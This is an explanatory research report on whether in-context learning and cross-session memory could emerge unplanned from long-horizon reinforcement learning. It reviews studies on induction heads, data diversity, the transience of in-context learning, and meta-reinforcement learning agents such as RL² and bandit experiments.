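# Whether in-context learning and memory can emerge unplanned from long-horizon reinforcement learning

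## The argument and the terms it uses

In-context learning is a language model's ability to get better at a task from information in its current input, with no change to the model itself. For example, if a user pastes in five customer complaints with the product names marked, then a sixth without, the model will usually name the sixth product. On the usual account, this ability was a by-product of training models to predict text. Some people who forecast AI progress think something similar could happen again on a longer timescale. They suggest that reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on work that spans many separate sittings could produce agents that keep notes for their own later use, or that change themselves, without anyone designing the behaviour.

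Dwarkesh Patel made a short version of this argument in October 2025 in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, written after he interviewed Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. In Patel's account, Sutton argues that most of the computing power spent on a language model goes into running it for users, that the model learns nothing during that time, and that learning on the job will therefore need a new architecture. Patel is less sure of that conclusion. He writes that in-context learning "emerged spontaneously" from the incentive to process long sequences. If information could flow across sequences longer than a model's current input limit, models might learn to learn across those too.

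Patel's example is supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. Developers normally do this, but Patel imagines giving it to the model as a tool, which the model could call as it calls a search engine to train itself on material it picks. Reinforcement learning would reward the model for solving problems too large for its input, and so for teaching itself well. Patel calls himself "genuinely agnostic" about how well such techniques will work and notes that he is not an AI researcher, but he wouldn't be surprised if they more or less reproduced continual learning. Researcher friends have told him that the most naive version, fine-tuning a model on everything it observes, does not work well in practice.

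### Training, sessions and memory

A language model is a neural network whose weights, often many billions of numbers, determine how it turns input into output. Pretraining largely sets these weights. The network processes an enormous body of text and, at every point, assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable.

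Reinforcement learning usually follows. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) sets the problem up in the standard way. An agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment responds with the next observation. The environment is everything outside the part that makes the decisions. It also emits a reward, a single number that measures progress towards a goal, and the agent's task is to maximise some total of these rewards. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything the agent has seen and done so far. In a language-model agent, the network is the policy and its actions are the tokens it writes, including those that make up a command to run a program or open a file. Training raises the probability of actions from attempts that scored well.

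The textbook agent can draw on "everything it has seen and done so far", but a language model can take only a limited amount of text into account at one time, called its context window. A session is one stretch of work within one context, and it ends when the system clears that context. An episode is the stretch of behaviour over which reinforcement learning adds up reward, and it may contain one session or many. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) described the common practice of the time as short episodes, with little or no information carried from one to the next and an agent that aims only at results within the current one. Multi-session reinforcement learning would instead add up reward over several sessions, so that an action in one session can get credit for reward in a later one.

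A small calculation shows what this changes. Suppose an agent can write a note in session 1. The note costs $c$ in reward, because it takes time away from the task, and it raises the reward of session 2 by $b$. If the episode ends with session 1, writing the note changes the total reward by

$$\Delta = -c,$$

and training pushes against it. If the episode covers both sessions, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks reward that arrives a session later, the change is

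$$\Delta = \gamma b - c.$$

Training now favours the note whenever $b > c/\gamma$. Silver and Sutton likewise write that a step may do harm in the short term and still contribute to long-term success. The formula leaves out how the learner discovers that the note caused the reward. An episode contains thousands of actions, and working out which of them led to a reward is the problem of credit assignment.

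The note also has to be stored in a channel, which is any place where information can persist from one session to a later one, such as a file, an instruction text or the weights. External memory is information that an agent leaves outside its network and context and later uses. Self-modification is an agent changing the instructions, tools or weights that govern its own later behaviour. The two overlap somewhat. For example, a file that lists the bugs found on Monday is plain memory, but if the agent adds a line to that file saying to run the tests before every change, it is doing something closer to editing its instructions.

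Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience after the main training ends. In-context learning doesn't qualify because its effects vanish with the context, although Silver and Sutton count both in-context adaptation and weight updates as ways for a reinforcement learner to adapt. When Patel writes that models could "meta-learn" across windows, he means a process with two nested loops. A slow outer loop adjusts the weights over many tasks, producing a system with a fast inner loop that learns within each task. This is called meta-reinforcement learning when the outer loop is reinforcement learning over many varied tasks. Patel compares the outer loop to evolution, which produced animals that learn during their own lives.

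### Four premises and a conclusion

Set out step by step, the argument runs:

1. In-context learning was not a training target.
2. It appeared because the training objective rewarded it and the architecture allowed it.
3. Training across sessions, with a channel between them, creates the same incentive for memory and self-modification.
4. Reinforcement learning can find the behaviour.

Conclusion: memory and self-modification can emerge from long-horizon reinforcement learning without anyone planning them.

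Patel states the first three premises fairly openly in his essay. Premises 1 and 2 are claims about the past, and researchers have tested them by training small models from scratch on controlled data. He leaves premise 4 mostly implicit, and his agnosticism probably applies to that premise.

People who make this argument often conflate three claims: that an incentive exists, that training exposes the learner to it, and that the learner acts on it. For example, a coding agent has an incentive to keep a log if doing so would help it finish a week-long job faster. Training does not expose the agent to that incentive if every episode ends after one session, or if the developers wipe the disk between sessions. Even with week-long episodes and an intact disk, the algorithm cannot reinforce logging if the agent never tries it. Premise 3 covers the first two claims, and premise 4 covers the third.

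Premise 3 also depends heavily on the word "same". Patel himself describes next-token prediction as reinforcement learning with one-token episodes, in which the model gets a reward at each token according to how well it predicted. He contrasts this with reinforcement learning on final outcomes, where a model learns on the order of one bit per episode, and an episode may run to tens of thousands of tokens. Joining ten such sessions into one episode with a single reward at the end would make the feedback ten times sparser. The argument therefore requires cross-session memory to emerge from feedback that might arrive once in several hundred thousand tokens, whereas in-context learning emerged from feedback at every token.

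In pretraining, the model only has to learn to use information that a human author has already put in the input. To use memory across sessions, an agent must first decide to record information, when doing so has no immediate benefit, and later look for it, and neither step is rewarded without the other.

However, reinforcement learning on language models starts from a model pretrained on human text. Patel observes that developers have used it to train models to reach gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad and to write whole working applications, and that this would have been impossible without that pretraining. Human text also contains many diaries, to-do lists and handover documents, so a pretrained model may well try writing a note early in training, whereas a blank network acting at random almost never would. This seems to be the best general reason to take premise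 4 seriously, though how widely it applies is an empirical question.

### Four degrees of "unplanned"

"Unplanned" here means that the developers neither demonstrated the behaviour nor directly rewarded it. Cases vary considerably in how closely they fit this definition, so this report sorts them into four degrees.

At degree 1, the planned end of the scale, developers reward or demonstrate the behaviour itself. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) does this with agents that search for documents to answer questions. Its training reward adds a score for the final answer, between 0 and 1, to a bonus for progress in retrieving relevant material, also between 0 and 1 but multiplied by 0.25. A fully correct answer therefore always scores higher than a fully wrong one, but when two attempts give similar answers, the one with the better search scores higher. Training of this kind compares several attempts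 at the same question, so when all of them get the same answer score, only the bonus gives the agent something to learn from. This is a large part of why developers reward intermediate behaviour, and it suggests that rewarding outcomes alone often leaves a learner without guidance.

Degree 2 covers cases where the developers supply a memory channel and let the task reward determine whether and how the model uses it. Patel's fine-tuning tool is an example. Developers would build the tool, connect it to the weights and make its effects last, but nobody would tell the model what to train itself on or when. If it worked, the model's skill in using the tool would be emergent.

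At degree 3, the channel exists for reasons other than memory. A coding agent has a file system because programs are stored in files. If its developers reward it only for passing tests, and it starts leaving a progress log in the project for its next session, they planned neither the habit nor the use of the file system as memory. In 2025, Silver and Sutton pointed to prototype agents that operate a computer through the same interface a person uses, which usually gives them similar channels, such as documents, browser tabs and email drafts.

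Degree 4 covers cases where the developers did not intend training to reward the behaviour at all. In-context learning is the standard example, if premise 1 holds, but only in the first models that showed it, since developers now know about the ability and want it. In reinforcement learning, developers might intend every session to start clean but overlook one cache folder when they wipe the disk, and the agents might learn to pass information between sessions through it.

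The scale grades what the developers did in a particular training run. The same note-taking habit can be degree 1 in one company's model and degree 3 in another's, and outsiders often can't tell which without a description of the training. The scale also doesn't measure originality, since an agent at degree 3 that keeps a log may be copying a practice it met many times in human text. The degrees matter for a forecast because a degree 2 result requires a developer to build something, while degrees 3 and 4 could arise in training that developers run for entirely different purposes.

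### The general thesis behind the argument

The broadest form of the idea is the reward-is-enough hypothesis of Silver and colleagues, all then at the AI company DeepMind. It holds that everything we call intelligence, from perception to language, can be explained as a means for an agent to get more reward from its environment. Their example is a squirrel that acts to minimise hunger. To do that well in a real forest, it needs to perceive nuts, plan where to hide them and remember where it put them, so maximising a single simple reward requires memory, among many other abilities. They claim that these abilities arise implicitly while the agent pursues a reward for something else. They distinguish this from the trivial point that one can produce any behaviour by choosing a reward for it, which is the same as degree 1.

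Their argument about learning bears most directly on premise 3. An early human might be born in the Arctic or in Africa, farm or hunt, and face locusts or war. No agent can start with the knowledge needed for all these possible lives, so an agent that maximises reward has to learn as it goes, and this matters more the longer and richer its life is. Similarly, a language-model agent that works in one company's software for months has to learn the company's undocumented quirks as it works, because its weights can't contain them in advance.

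They rely on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, for evidence. In Go, it received a reward of zero until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It learned new openings, when to play safe and how to balance influence and territory, though no one had rewarded any of these separately. This shows that rewarding only the outcome can produce abilities nobody specified. It is weak evidence about memory, though, because a player can see nearly everything that matters on the Go board and would have little use for notes.

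Critics have challenged the hypothesis on several grounds. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called it so vague as to be almost meaningless, and complained that its proponents repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. The same complaint applies to memory. If an agent trained over many sessions keeps no notes, a defender can always reply that the environment did not require them. The claim can be tested only if someone says beforehand how much a note would be worth.

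In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object to using a single number as the reward, because real agents have conflicting aims and a weighted sum of those aims cannot reach every sensible compromise between them. They accept the hypothesis for "knowledge and learning", however, so most of their objection does not apply to memory. Two of their side remarks are still relevant to it. The first is that an agent that has only seen its current reward has no basis for adapting when the reward changes substantially, which is a concern for any agent that learns over a long working life. The second is that an agent might develop the machinery for several goals by itself, but it would have to modify its own internal structure to do so, and they think it more practical for people to design that machinery.

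Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) offer what amounts to a reply in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, although they address an older hypothesis of Sutton's, that maximising a summed reward can express any goal. They prove that a scalar reward can represent a set of preferences exactly when those preferences satisfy the four standard axioms of rational choice plus a fifth about time. A goal that needs several numbers must therefore break at least one axiom. For example, the goal might be to maximise reward X while keeping the average of Y at zero or above. If option A averages 0.5 on X and 0 on Y, and option B gives 1 on X and −1 on Y, A is preferred because B breaks the constraint. Suppose each is then mixed half and half with option C, which gives 0 on X and 1 on Y. The mixture with B averages 0.5 on X and 0 on Y, which meets the constraint and beats the mixture with A, at 0.25 and 0.5.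 Mixing both options with C has reversed the preference between them, which the axiom of independence forbids. One can still side with Vamplew and colleagues and reject the axiom.

The more serious doubt about premise 4 is that a reward contains little information. In a colloquium talk, LeCun (2022), a pioneer of deep learning, said that pure reinforcement learning gets a few bits of information for some samples, while methods that predict parts of their own input get millions of bits per sample. Silver and colleagues had anticipated this doubt, and they answer that an agent can draw on other signals too, including a value function, which is a learned estimate of how much reward lies ahead from the present situation. If this estimate reflected that sessions that open with good notes tend to go well, writing the notes could get credit at once, long before the final reward. But Silver and colleagues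 don't guarantee how much experience learning will take, and they concede that it will fail in some artificial environments. Four years later, Silver and Sutton observed that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that made chatbots usable, had replaced value functions with human judgement.

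## Why in-context learning appeared in language models

In-context learning became widely known through GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). A zero-shot prompt only described the task, a one-shot prompt added one worked example, and a few-shot prompt added several. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. A few solved trivia questions rarely contain the answer to the next one, so the examples presumably helped by showing what kind of answer to give. Across 42 benchmarks, few-shot scores rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores did, although some tasks stayed hard even for the largest model.

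According to Premise 1, nobody had set in-context learning as a training target. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) support this in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, noting that GPT-3 acquired the ability although its developers had made no specific effort to promote it through the objective or the data.

Almost twenty years earlier, Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001) had trained networks to do something very similar in *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*. They used recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry an internal state forward. Each training sequence came from a different quadratic function of two variables, with six random coefficients. At every step the network received a new pair of inputs and the correct answer for the previous pair, and had to predict the answer for the new one. It could therefore do well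 only by working out the current function from the answers so far. After training, a long short-term memory (LSTM) network with 5,373 weights could approximate any such function from 35 examples. Other recurrent designs failed even on simple logical functions.

In a companion paper, *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001) suggested that any recurrent network is potentially a learner of this kind. They regarded a network with random weights as a very inefficient learning machine that ordinary training improves. In their view, the training data make the difference, because they must include examples of many different mappings from input to output. They also examined a network trained on the sixteen logical functions of two inputs, and found that its memory cells labelled the functions with a four-digit binary code. The network had learned to recognise which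 of sixteen familiar functions applied, which is a more limited skill than learning a new one.

Probably nobody trained GPT-3 for in-context learning, but it is much less clear that nobody could have foreseen it. The 2001 method uses sequences that each follow their own rule, keeps the earlier answers in view, and penalises every wrong prediction. Ordinary text meets these conditions fairly well. Each document has its own characters, terms and formatting, the earlier words remain in the input, and training penalises every poor guess at the next token. Neither 2001 paper predicted that training on text would produce in-context learning, but a reader who noticed the resemblance could have. This somewhat supports the wider argument, because it means people can predict an unplanned ability from the training conditions if they know which ones matter.

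### The incentive in numbers

The usual training loss for a language model is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. Suppose a story contains an invented name, one of 1,024 equally likely ones, and uses it five times. For simplicity, treat the name as a single token and assume the model always knows when a name is due. A model that ignores the context gives the right name a probability of 1/1,024 each time, so the total loss is

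$$5 \times \left(-\log_2 \tfrac{1}{1024}\right) = 5 \times 10 = 50 \text{ bits}.$$

A model that copies can do no better on the first occurrence. If it then gives the earlier name a probability of 90%, its total is

$$10 + 4 \times (-\log_2 0.9) \approx 10.6 \text{ bits}.$$

Copying can also help when names repeat much less reliably. If a different name appears, a model that copies with 90% confidence has only 10% to spread over the other 1,023 names, so its loss is about 13.3 bits instead of 10. On average, copying still lowers the loss as long as the earlier name returns more than about a quarter of the time. The benefit appears at the same token where the model copies, so it is easy to attribute to copying during training.

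The model can't have stored an invented name in its weights, so the incentive to use the context is very large here. Most text is not like this. After "Marie", a model can often predict "Curie" without having seen the surname earlier in the document, because the pair appeared many times in its training data. Using the context and recalling from the weights both lower the loss, and the training objective doesn't distinguish between them.

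### Induction heads

GPT-3 is a transformer, a type of network built around attention. An attention head is a component that compares the current position in the text with earlier ones and copies information from those that match. Two such heads in successive layers are enough to copy a name. Suppose a story introduces "Velda Quorn" and, a page later, has just reached "Velda" again:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head has copied into every position a record of the token before it. The position of "Quorn" therefore carries the information that "Velda" came just before.
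2. In the second layer, an induction head compares the current token, "Velda", with these records and finds the match at "Quorn".
3. The induction head copies "Quorn" forward, which raises its probability as the next token.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) writes this pattern as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. The matching depends on the current text, so it also works on sequences unlike anything in the training data. Repeating an arbitrary sequence is a simple form of few-shot learning. The paper argues that these heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, including in large models and in tasks beyond literal copying.

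*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) provides causal evidence for part of this claim. Researchers gave language models synthetic token sequences to predict and set the output of every induction head to zero. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance, so larger models probably also have other ways to predict the sequences. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads made little or no difference.

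The circuit has the same problem as external memory, because a record of the previous token is useless until a later head reads it. Training solves this problem for induction heads, but under favourable conditions, because the error at a single token supplies a gradient for the weights of both heads at once. Even then, training can be slow. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed a minimal task with a modified transformer and found that the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length, so a context ten times longer would need about a hundred times as much training.

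### What the data must contain

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) varied the transformer and the text separately to find out which was responsible for in-context learning. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. A training sequence contained eight drawings, each followed by a numerical label, and then a ninth drawing whose label the model had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either memorise the labels, which Chan and colleagues call in-weights learning, or look for a matching drawing in the sequence.

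Their test for in-context learning used characters the model had never seen and reassigned the labels 0 and 1 in each sequence, so memorised labels didn't help. Their test for in-weights learning used familiar characters with their usual labels, but left the queried character out of the context.

The first property they varied was burstiness, the tendency of an item to appear in clusters. A surname may be absent from a thousand documents and then occur thirty times in one. In their bursty sequences, the queried character appeared three times among the eight examples. A distractor character also appeared three times, to stop the model from just answering with the most common label. A higher share of bursty sequences produced more in-context learning and less in-weights learning.

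Burstiness alone wasn't enough. With 90% of the sequences bursty, in-context learning improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and again at 12,800, a number reached by rotating and flipping the drawings. Giving each character several possible labels also helped. Using many different drawings of each character made the task harder but still improved in-context learning, because it hampered memorising more than looking up labels in the context.

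In most of these runs, the model either learned in context or memorised, whereas real language models do both. Chan and colleagues got a model to do both by making some characters much more common than others, with the frequency of the character of rank $x$ proportional to $1/x^{\alpha}$. At $\alpha = 1$, roughly the skew of words in natural languages, the model memorised the ten most common characters and still used the context for new ones. At $\alpha = 0$ it only learned in context, and at high values it mostly memorised.

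They then replaced the transformer with recurrent networks, including LSTMs, of the same depth and number of parameters. None of these ever beat chance on the in-context test. Hochreiter and colleagues' LSTM did learn within a sequence, but its 2001 training data changed the function every time, so it could not rely on memorising one. The labels in the 2022 data stayed fixed, which made memorising them possible.

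Later work added further conditions. *Contrast Matters* (2026) examines fine-tuning on a single real text task and varies how closely the prompt's examples resemble the target. It concludes that contrast among the examples makes the difference between in-context learning and indiscriminate copying of labels. If all the examples resemble the target equally, a model may be able to copy any of their labels without comparing them.

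### How many tasks it takes

Counting tasks is a cleaner way to study variety. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression, where one can calculate the best possible predictor exactly. A task is a hidden vector $w$ of eight numbers. The model receives up to 16 examples $(x_j, y_j)$, where $y_j$ is $w \cdot x_j$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and at each point it predicts the next $y$. During training, the hidden vector always came from a fixed list of $M$ vectors.

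If a model knows the list, its best estimate is a weighted average of the vectors on it,

$$\hat{w} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \left(y_j - w^{(i)} \cdot x_j\right)^2\right),$$

which gives more weight to the vectors that fit the examples well. This is the optimal predictor for the training data, but for a vector that isn't on the list it can only blend the wrong answers. The alternative is ridge regression,

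$$\hat{w} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y,$$

where $X$ and $y$ collect the examples seen so far. Ridge regression ignores the list and is optimal when the hidden vector could be anything, with each of its numbers drawn from a bell curve.

Transformers trained on few tasks behaved like the list-based predictor and did badly on new vectors, while those trained on many tasks came close to ridge regression and solved new ones. For an eight-layer model, the threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More training data from the same list pushed this model towards memorising below the threshold and towards the general method above it. A smaller, four-layer model had its threshold at about 2,900 tasks.

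This fits poorly with premise 2, which says that in-context learning appeared because the training objective rewarded it. The list-based predictor had the best possible score on the training objective, however long the list. The models that could solve new tasks scored slightly worse than that, so their general ability came partly from a failure to optimise fully. Also consistent with this, weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold considerably, while extra layers or wider internal representations raised it. Larger models can store a longer list, and seem to need more variety before they stop memorising it.

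*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports a similar division on another kind of data. Researchers trained transformers for a million steps on sequences generated by 8 to 1,024 Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. Throughout training, and for every number of chains, the models' predictions closely matched one of four idealised predictors, two that memorise and two that generalise. The models' attention patterns supported the same classification.

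### Working memory and slow starts

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, found an intermediate stage between memorising and general learning. They made each task from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, by scrambling the pixels with a random transformation and shuffling the labels. The model saw a task's labelled images one after another. When trained on few tasks, it memorised them all and did not improve as it saw more examples. With more tasks, it used the examples to identify which familiar task they came from, much as the 2001 network did with its binary code. It learned unseen tasks from their examples only when trained on at least 8,192 tasks.

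At that stage the ability was quite general. A transformer trained only on scrambled digits got 73.7% right on unseen digit tasks after 99 examples, and 62.2% on pictures of clothing, where guessing would give 10%. Ordinary gradient descent, which adjusted the weights after every example, reached 70.3% and 50.8%. An LSTM trained the same way as the transformer reached only 25.4% and 28.1%.

Kirsch and colleagues attribute the gap to state size, the amount of information a network can carry from the examples to the next prediction. When they varied state size across several architectures, networks with similar state sizes learned about equally well, even when their numbers of weights differed greatly. An LSTM's state has a fixed size, while a transformer's grows with the length of its input. This probably helps explain why an LSTM was enough in 2001, when it only had to hold the six coefficients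 of a quadratic function.

General learning also tended to arrive late. The training loss barely moved for around 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply, so a developer who stopped at step 30,000 would have concluded that the model could not learn this way. More tasks made this plateau longer and larger batches made it shorter, and some runs were still stuck when training ended at 50,000 steps. The plateau disappeared when part of every batch used a single fixed shuffling of the labels. The model memorised that easy part first and then learned the general method. Kirsch and colleagues suspect that language has a similar effect, because it contains many patterns that are easy to memorise.

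### Why the ability can fade

In 2023, Singh and colleagues repeated Chan and colleagues' setup but trained for up to 50 million steps instead of 500,000. Every training sequence was bursty, so the context always contained the answer, and a model could solve the task completely by using it. In-context learning rose to a peak, then declined and eventually disappeared as the models slowly came to rely on memorised labels instead. The training loss fell the whole time, so a developer watching only the loss would not have noticed the decline.

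Making the model deeper had no consistent effect on the decline. Using more characters slowed it, and so did a moderate skew towards common ones, probably because each rare character then appears less often and takes longer to memorise. A stronger skew, with $\alpha = 2$, prevented in-context learning from appearing. Adding a penalty on large weights seemed to stop the decline. In-context learning also declined when Singh and colleagues replaced the drawings with token representations from Meta's LLaMA language models. These were still small transformers on an artificial task, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to full-size language models. Singh and colleagues mainly worry about small models that developers train for a very long time to make them cheap to run.

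If training ends up favouring memorised labels, it's puzzling that in-context learning appears at all. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied this in a two-layer transformer whose sequences contained two labelled drawings of characters and a query. By the end of training, the model used a hybrid strategy: it had memorised each character's label, but gave that label only if it appeared in the context. They showed this by swapping the two labels in the context. The model followed the swapped labels early in training, but gave the memorised ones late in training.

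Both strategies used the same second-layer heads, but the first-layer heads stopped copying from the previous token and began to attend to their own position. The shared second-layer heads explain why in-context learning appears at all. A network trained on data where only in-context learning works got stuck on a plateau, but it learned quickly when the researchers inserted the finished second layer from a network with the hybrid strategy. That layer might have kept traces of earlier in-context learning, so they repeated the test with layers from a network trained only on data where the hybrid strategy works. Layers taken after about 10 to 32 million training sequences still helped, while earlier and later ones didn't.

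On this account, in-context learning appeared because it lowered the loss, lay close to the path towards the hybrid strategy, and formed faster. Where the hybrid strategy had already formed, in-context learning never appeared. A small mathematical model of the race has a loss of the form

$$L = (L_{\text{context}} + \mu)\, L_{\text{hybrid}} + \alpha\, C.$$

Here $L_{\text{context}}$ and $L_{\text{hybrid}}$ measure how far each strategy is from complete, and $C$ is a penalty for keeping both. If $\mu$ is above zero, only the hybrid strategy can bring the total to zero, so it eventually prevails, even if in-context learning forms first. If $\mu$ is zero, either strategy can do so, and whichever forms first stays. This suggested that in-context learning would last if it were as good as the hybrid strategy. To test this, the researchers made the matching drawing in the context identical to the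 query, which made it easier to look up. In-context learning then persisted in both the two-layer network and a twelve-layer one.

*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (October 2026) offers a theory that connects this race to the variety of the data. It analyses a synthetic corpus of $N$ documents with $T$ words each, generated from $D$ topics and a vocabulary of $K$ words. A specialised model has learned the topics. An in-context model only counts the words in the current document and adds one to each count, so with a ten-word vocabulary, a word that has made up 3 of the first 10 gets a probability of $(3+1)/(10+10)$, or 20%. Above a certain number of topics, transformers learn the counting solution first, keep it for a while and then switch to the specialised one. They keep the counting solution longer when there are more topics.

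In the experiments, losses from many different settings fell on common curves when plotted against $NT/DK$, the number of words in the corpus divided by the number of word probabilities a specialised model has to learn. A hundred times as many topics would therefore require about a hundred times as much text for the same degree of specialisation. This may be part of why large language models have kept their ability to learn in context, since human text is enormously varied and few documents repeat often.

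### Premises 1 and 2 in the light of the experiments

Premise 1 holds for the first large language models, but Premise 2 leaves out too much. The training objective rewarded good predictions however the network made them, and in the regression experiments it slightly favoured memorising. The transformer architecture allowed both memorising and in-context learning. In-context learning developed where the data contained more patterns than the weights could easily absorb and the network had enough working memory for the current pattern. Even then, memorising sometimes replaced it later.

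The same conditions would probably apply to memory across sessions. If a coding agent trains on 50 software projects, thousands of times each, its weights can come to contain every undocumented quirk of those projects, and a note about them then adds nothing. In the earlier calculation, the note's benefit $b$ shrinks as the agent memorises the projects, until writing the note is no longer worthwhile. Note-taking could therefore appear early in training and fade later, while the agent's reward kept rising. If the agent instead trained on 50,000 projects, once or twice each, $b$ would stay high.

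*A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) documents that reinforcement learning can teach a network to learn within a task from its rewards, but the training tasks still need a source of variety. In pretraining, human text provided it. Chan and colleagues found that clusters and a long tail of rare items encouraged in-context learning in their experiments, and pointed out that designers of reinforcement learning environments generally make them uniform instead. Developers who want agents to work in unfamiliar companies have good commercial reasons to build more varied environments, and might supply the missing variety without intending to produce memory.

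## What small agents learn from reward across episodes

Language models learned to use their context with the help of feedback at every token and the variety of human text. Small agents trained from scratch on reward have neither, so they are a good test of whether reward alone can produce learning and memory. In 2016 two groups showed that it can, by training small networks on many related tasks and then testing them on new ones. The networks improved as they gained experience of a new task, without any change to their weights.

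Both groups were hoping for this result. They gave the networks a memory and let the task reward determine how the networks used it, but neither group showed the networks how to learn or rewarded any particular way of learning, so the result is degree 2.

### Two levers and five pulls

A toy example shows where the incentive comes from. One of two levers pays 1 at every pull and the other pays 0. Chance decides afresh for each task which is which, and the agent gets five pulls. An agent without memory can't tell the levers apart, so each pull pays 0.5 on average and the task pays

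$$5 \times 0.5 = 2.5.$$

An agent that remembers its first pull knows from then on which lever pays. If it got 1 it stays, and if it got 0 it switches, so it can expect

$$0.5 + 4 \times 1 = 4.5.$$

With $N$ pulls, the agent's total is $N/2$ without memory and $N - 1/2$ with it, so memory adds $(N-1)/2$. This gain is zero for a single pull and grows by $1/2$ with each additional pull.

Training also doesn't have to find the whole strategy at once. An agent that stays after a 1 but picks at random after a 0 already has an expected reward of about 4.03, and even a slight tendency to stay after a 1 slightly raises the expected reward on the next pull. This makes the lever problem much easier than learning to use a note between sessions, where writing the note brings no reward until the agent also reads it.

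The rewarded lever changes from task to task, so the weights can only store a method for finding it. This method is the inner loop of meta-reinforcement learning.

### Learning with frozen weights

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, built the two loops as follows:

1. Draw a task at random and let a recurrent network act in it. At every step the network receives the current state, its own last action, the reward that followed and a signal for whether the attempt has ended.
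2. When an attempt ends, restart the task but keep the network's hidden state, the numbers it carries from one step to the next.
3. After a fixed number of attempts, reset the hidden state and draw a new task.
4. Adjust the weights to raise the total reward over all the attempts at a task.

Duan and colleagues call each attempt an "episode" and the whole series a "trial". Their trial is what this report has so far called an episode, because training adds up reward over the whole series. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an agent that maximises reward over several attempts implicitly needs to explore a new task as fast as possible, because what it finds out early raises the reward of every later attempt.

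The hidden state passes from one attempt to the next automatically, so the agent doesn't have to choose to save anything. By the definition of a session, the whole series of attempts is one session, however many times the task restarts.

The clearest demonstration comes from an agent that had to find a target in a randomly generated 5 by 5 maze, seeing only images from inside it. The agent received +1 for reaching the target and lost 0.04 at every time step. It got two attempts at each maze, with the walls and target unchanged. On mazes it had never seen, its successful first attempts took 52.4 steps on average and its successful second attempts took 39.1. In 91.7% of the mazes, the second attempt was no longer than the first. When given five attempts, although it had trained with two, it roughly kept its gains, averaging 42.6 to 43.9 steps on the last three. In 9 by 9 mazes, the average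 fell from 180.1 steps on the first attempt to 151.8 on the second, and the second attempt was no longer than the first in only 71.4% of mazes. These figures come from the best of several training runs, which varied greatly. Even this agent occasionally forgot where the target was and searched for it again.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, independently developed nearly the same method and tested it on a task with two levers. Each lever gave a reward of 1 with its own fixed probability, drawn at random for each task, and the agent had 100 pulls. After 20,000 training tasks, they froze the weights of their 48-unit LSTM and tested it on new levers. The best five of 100 training settings beat Thompson sampling, a standard method for such problems, but did somewhat worse than the Gittins index, which is close to the best possible strategy. When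 they stopped giving the network its past rewards as input, it performed at chance, like the agent without memory in the toy example.

The agents learned methods specific to the kind of task they were trained on. An agent trained on pairs of levers whose reward probabilities always added up to 1 learned to treat a failure on one lever as evidence that the other was better. This helped on new pairs of the same kind but hurt on independent levers, where a failure on one is not evidence about the other. In another experiment, the reward probabilities changed quickly in some tasks and slowly in others, and the agent gave recent results more weight when they changed quickly. No one had programmed this adjustment, and it isn't part of the algorithm that trained the weights.

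### Paying for information

In the two-lever example, an agent can learn without giving up any reward. Writing a note does require giving something up, so a better comparison is an experiment in which Wang and colleagues gave the agent eleven levers and five pulls. Nine levers gave a reward of 1 and one gave 5, and the position of the good lever changed from task to task. The eleventh lever gave between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identified the good lever. For example, a reward of 0.2 meant that lever 2 was the good one.

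On the first pull, the eleventh lever pays 0.55 on average, while a lever picked from the other ten pays 1.4. An agent that cares only about its next reward should therefore avoid it. Over all five pulls, though, an agent that starts with it can expect

$$0.55 + 4 \times 5 = 20.55,$$

while one that tries the ordinary levers until it finds the good one can expect 11. The trained agent pulled the eleventh lever once and then the good lever four times. Thompson sampling, even with correct information about how the payouts vary, searched through the ordinary levers.

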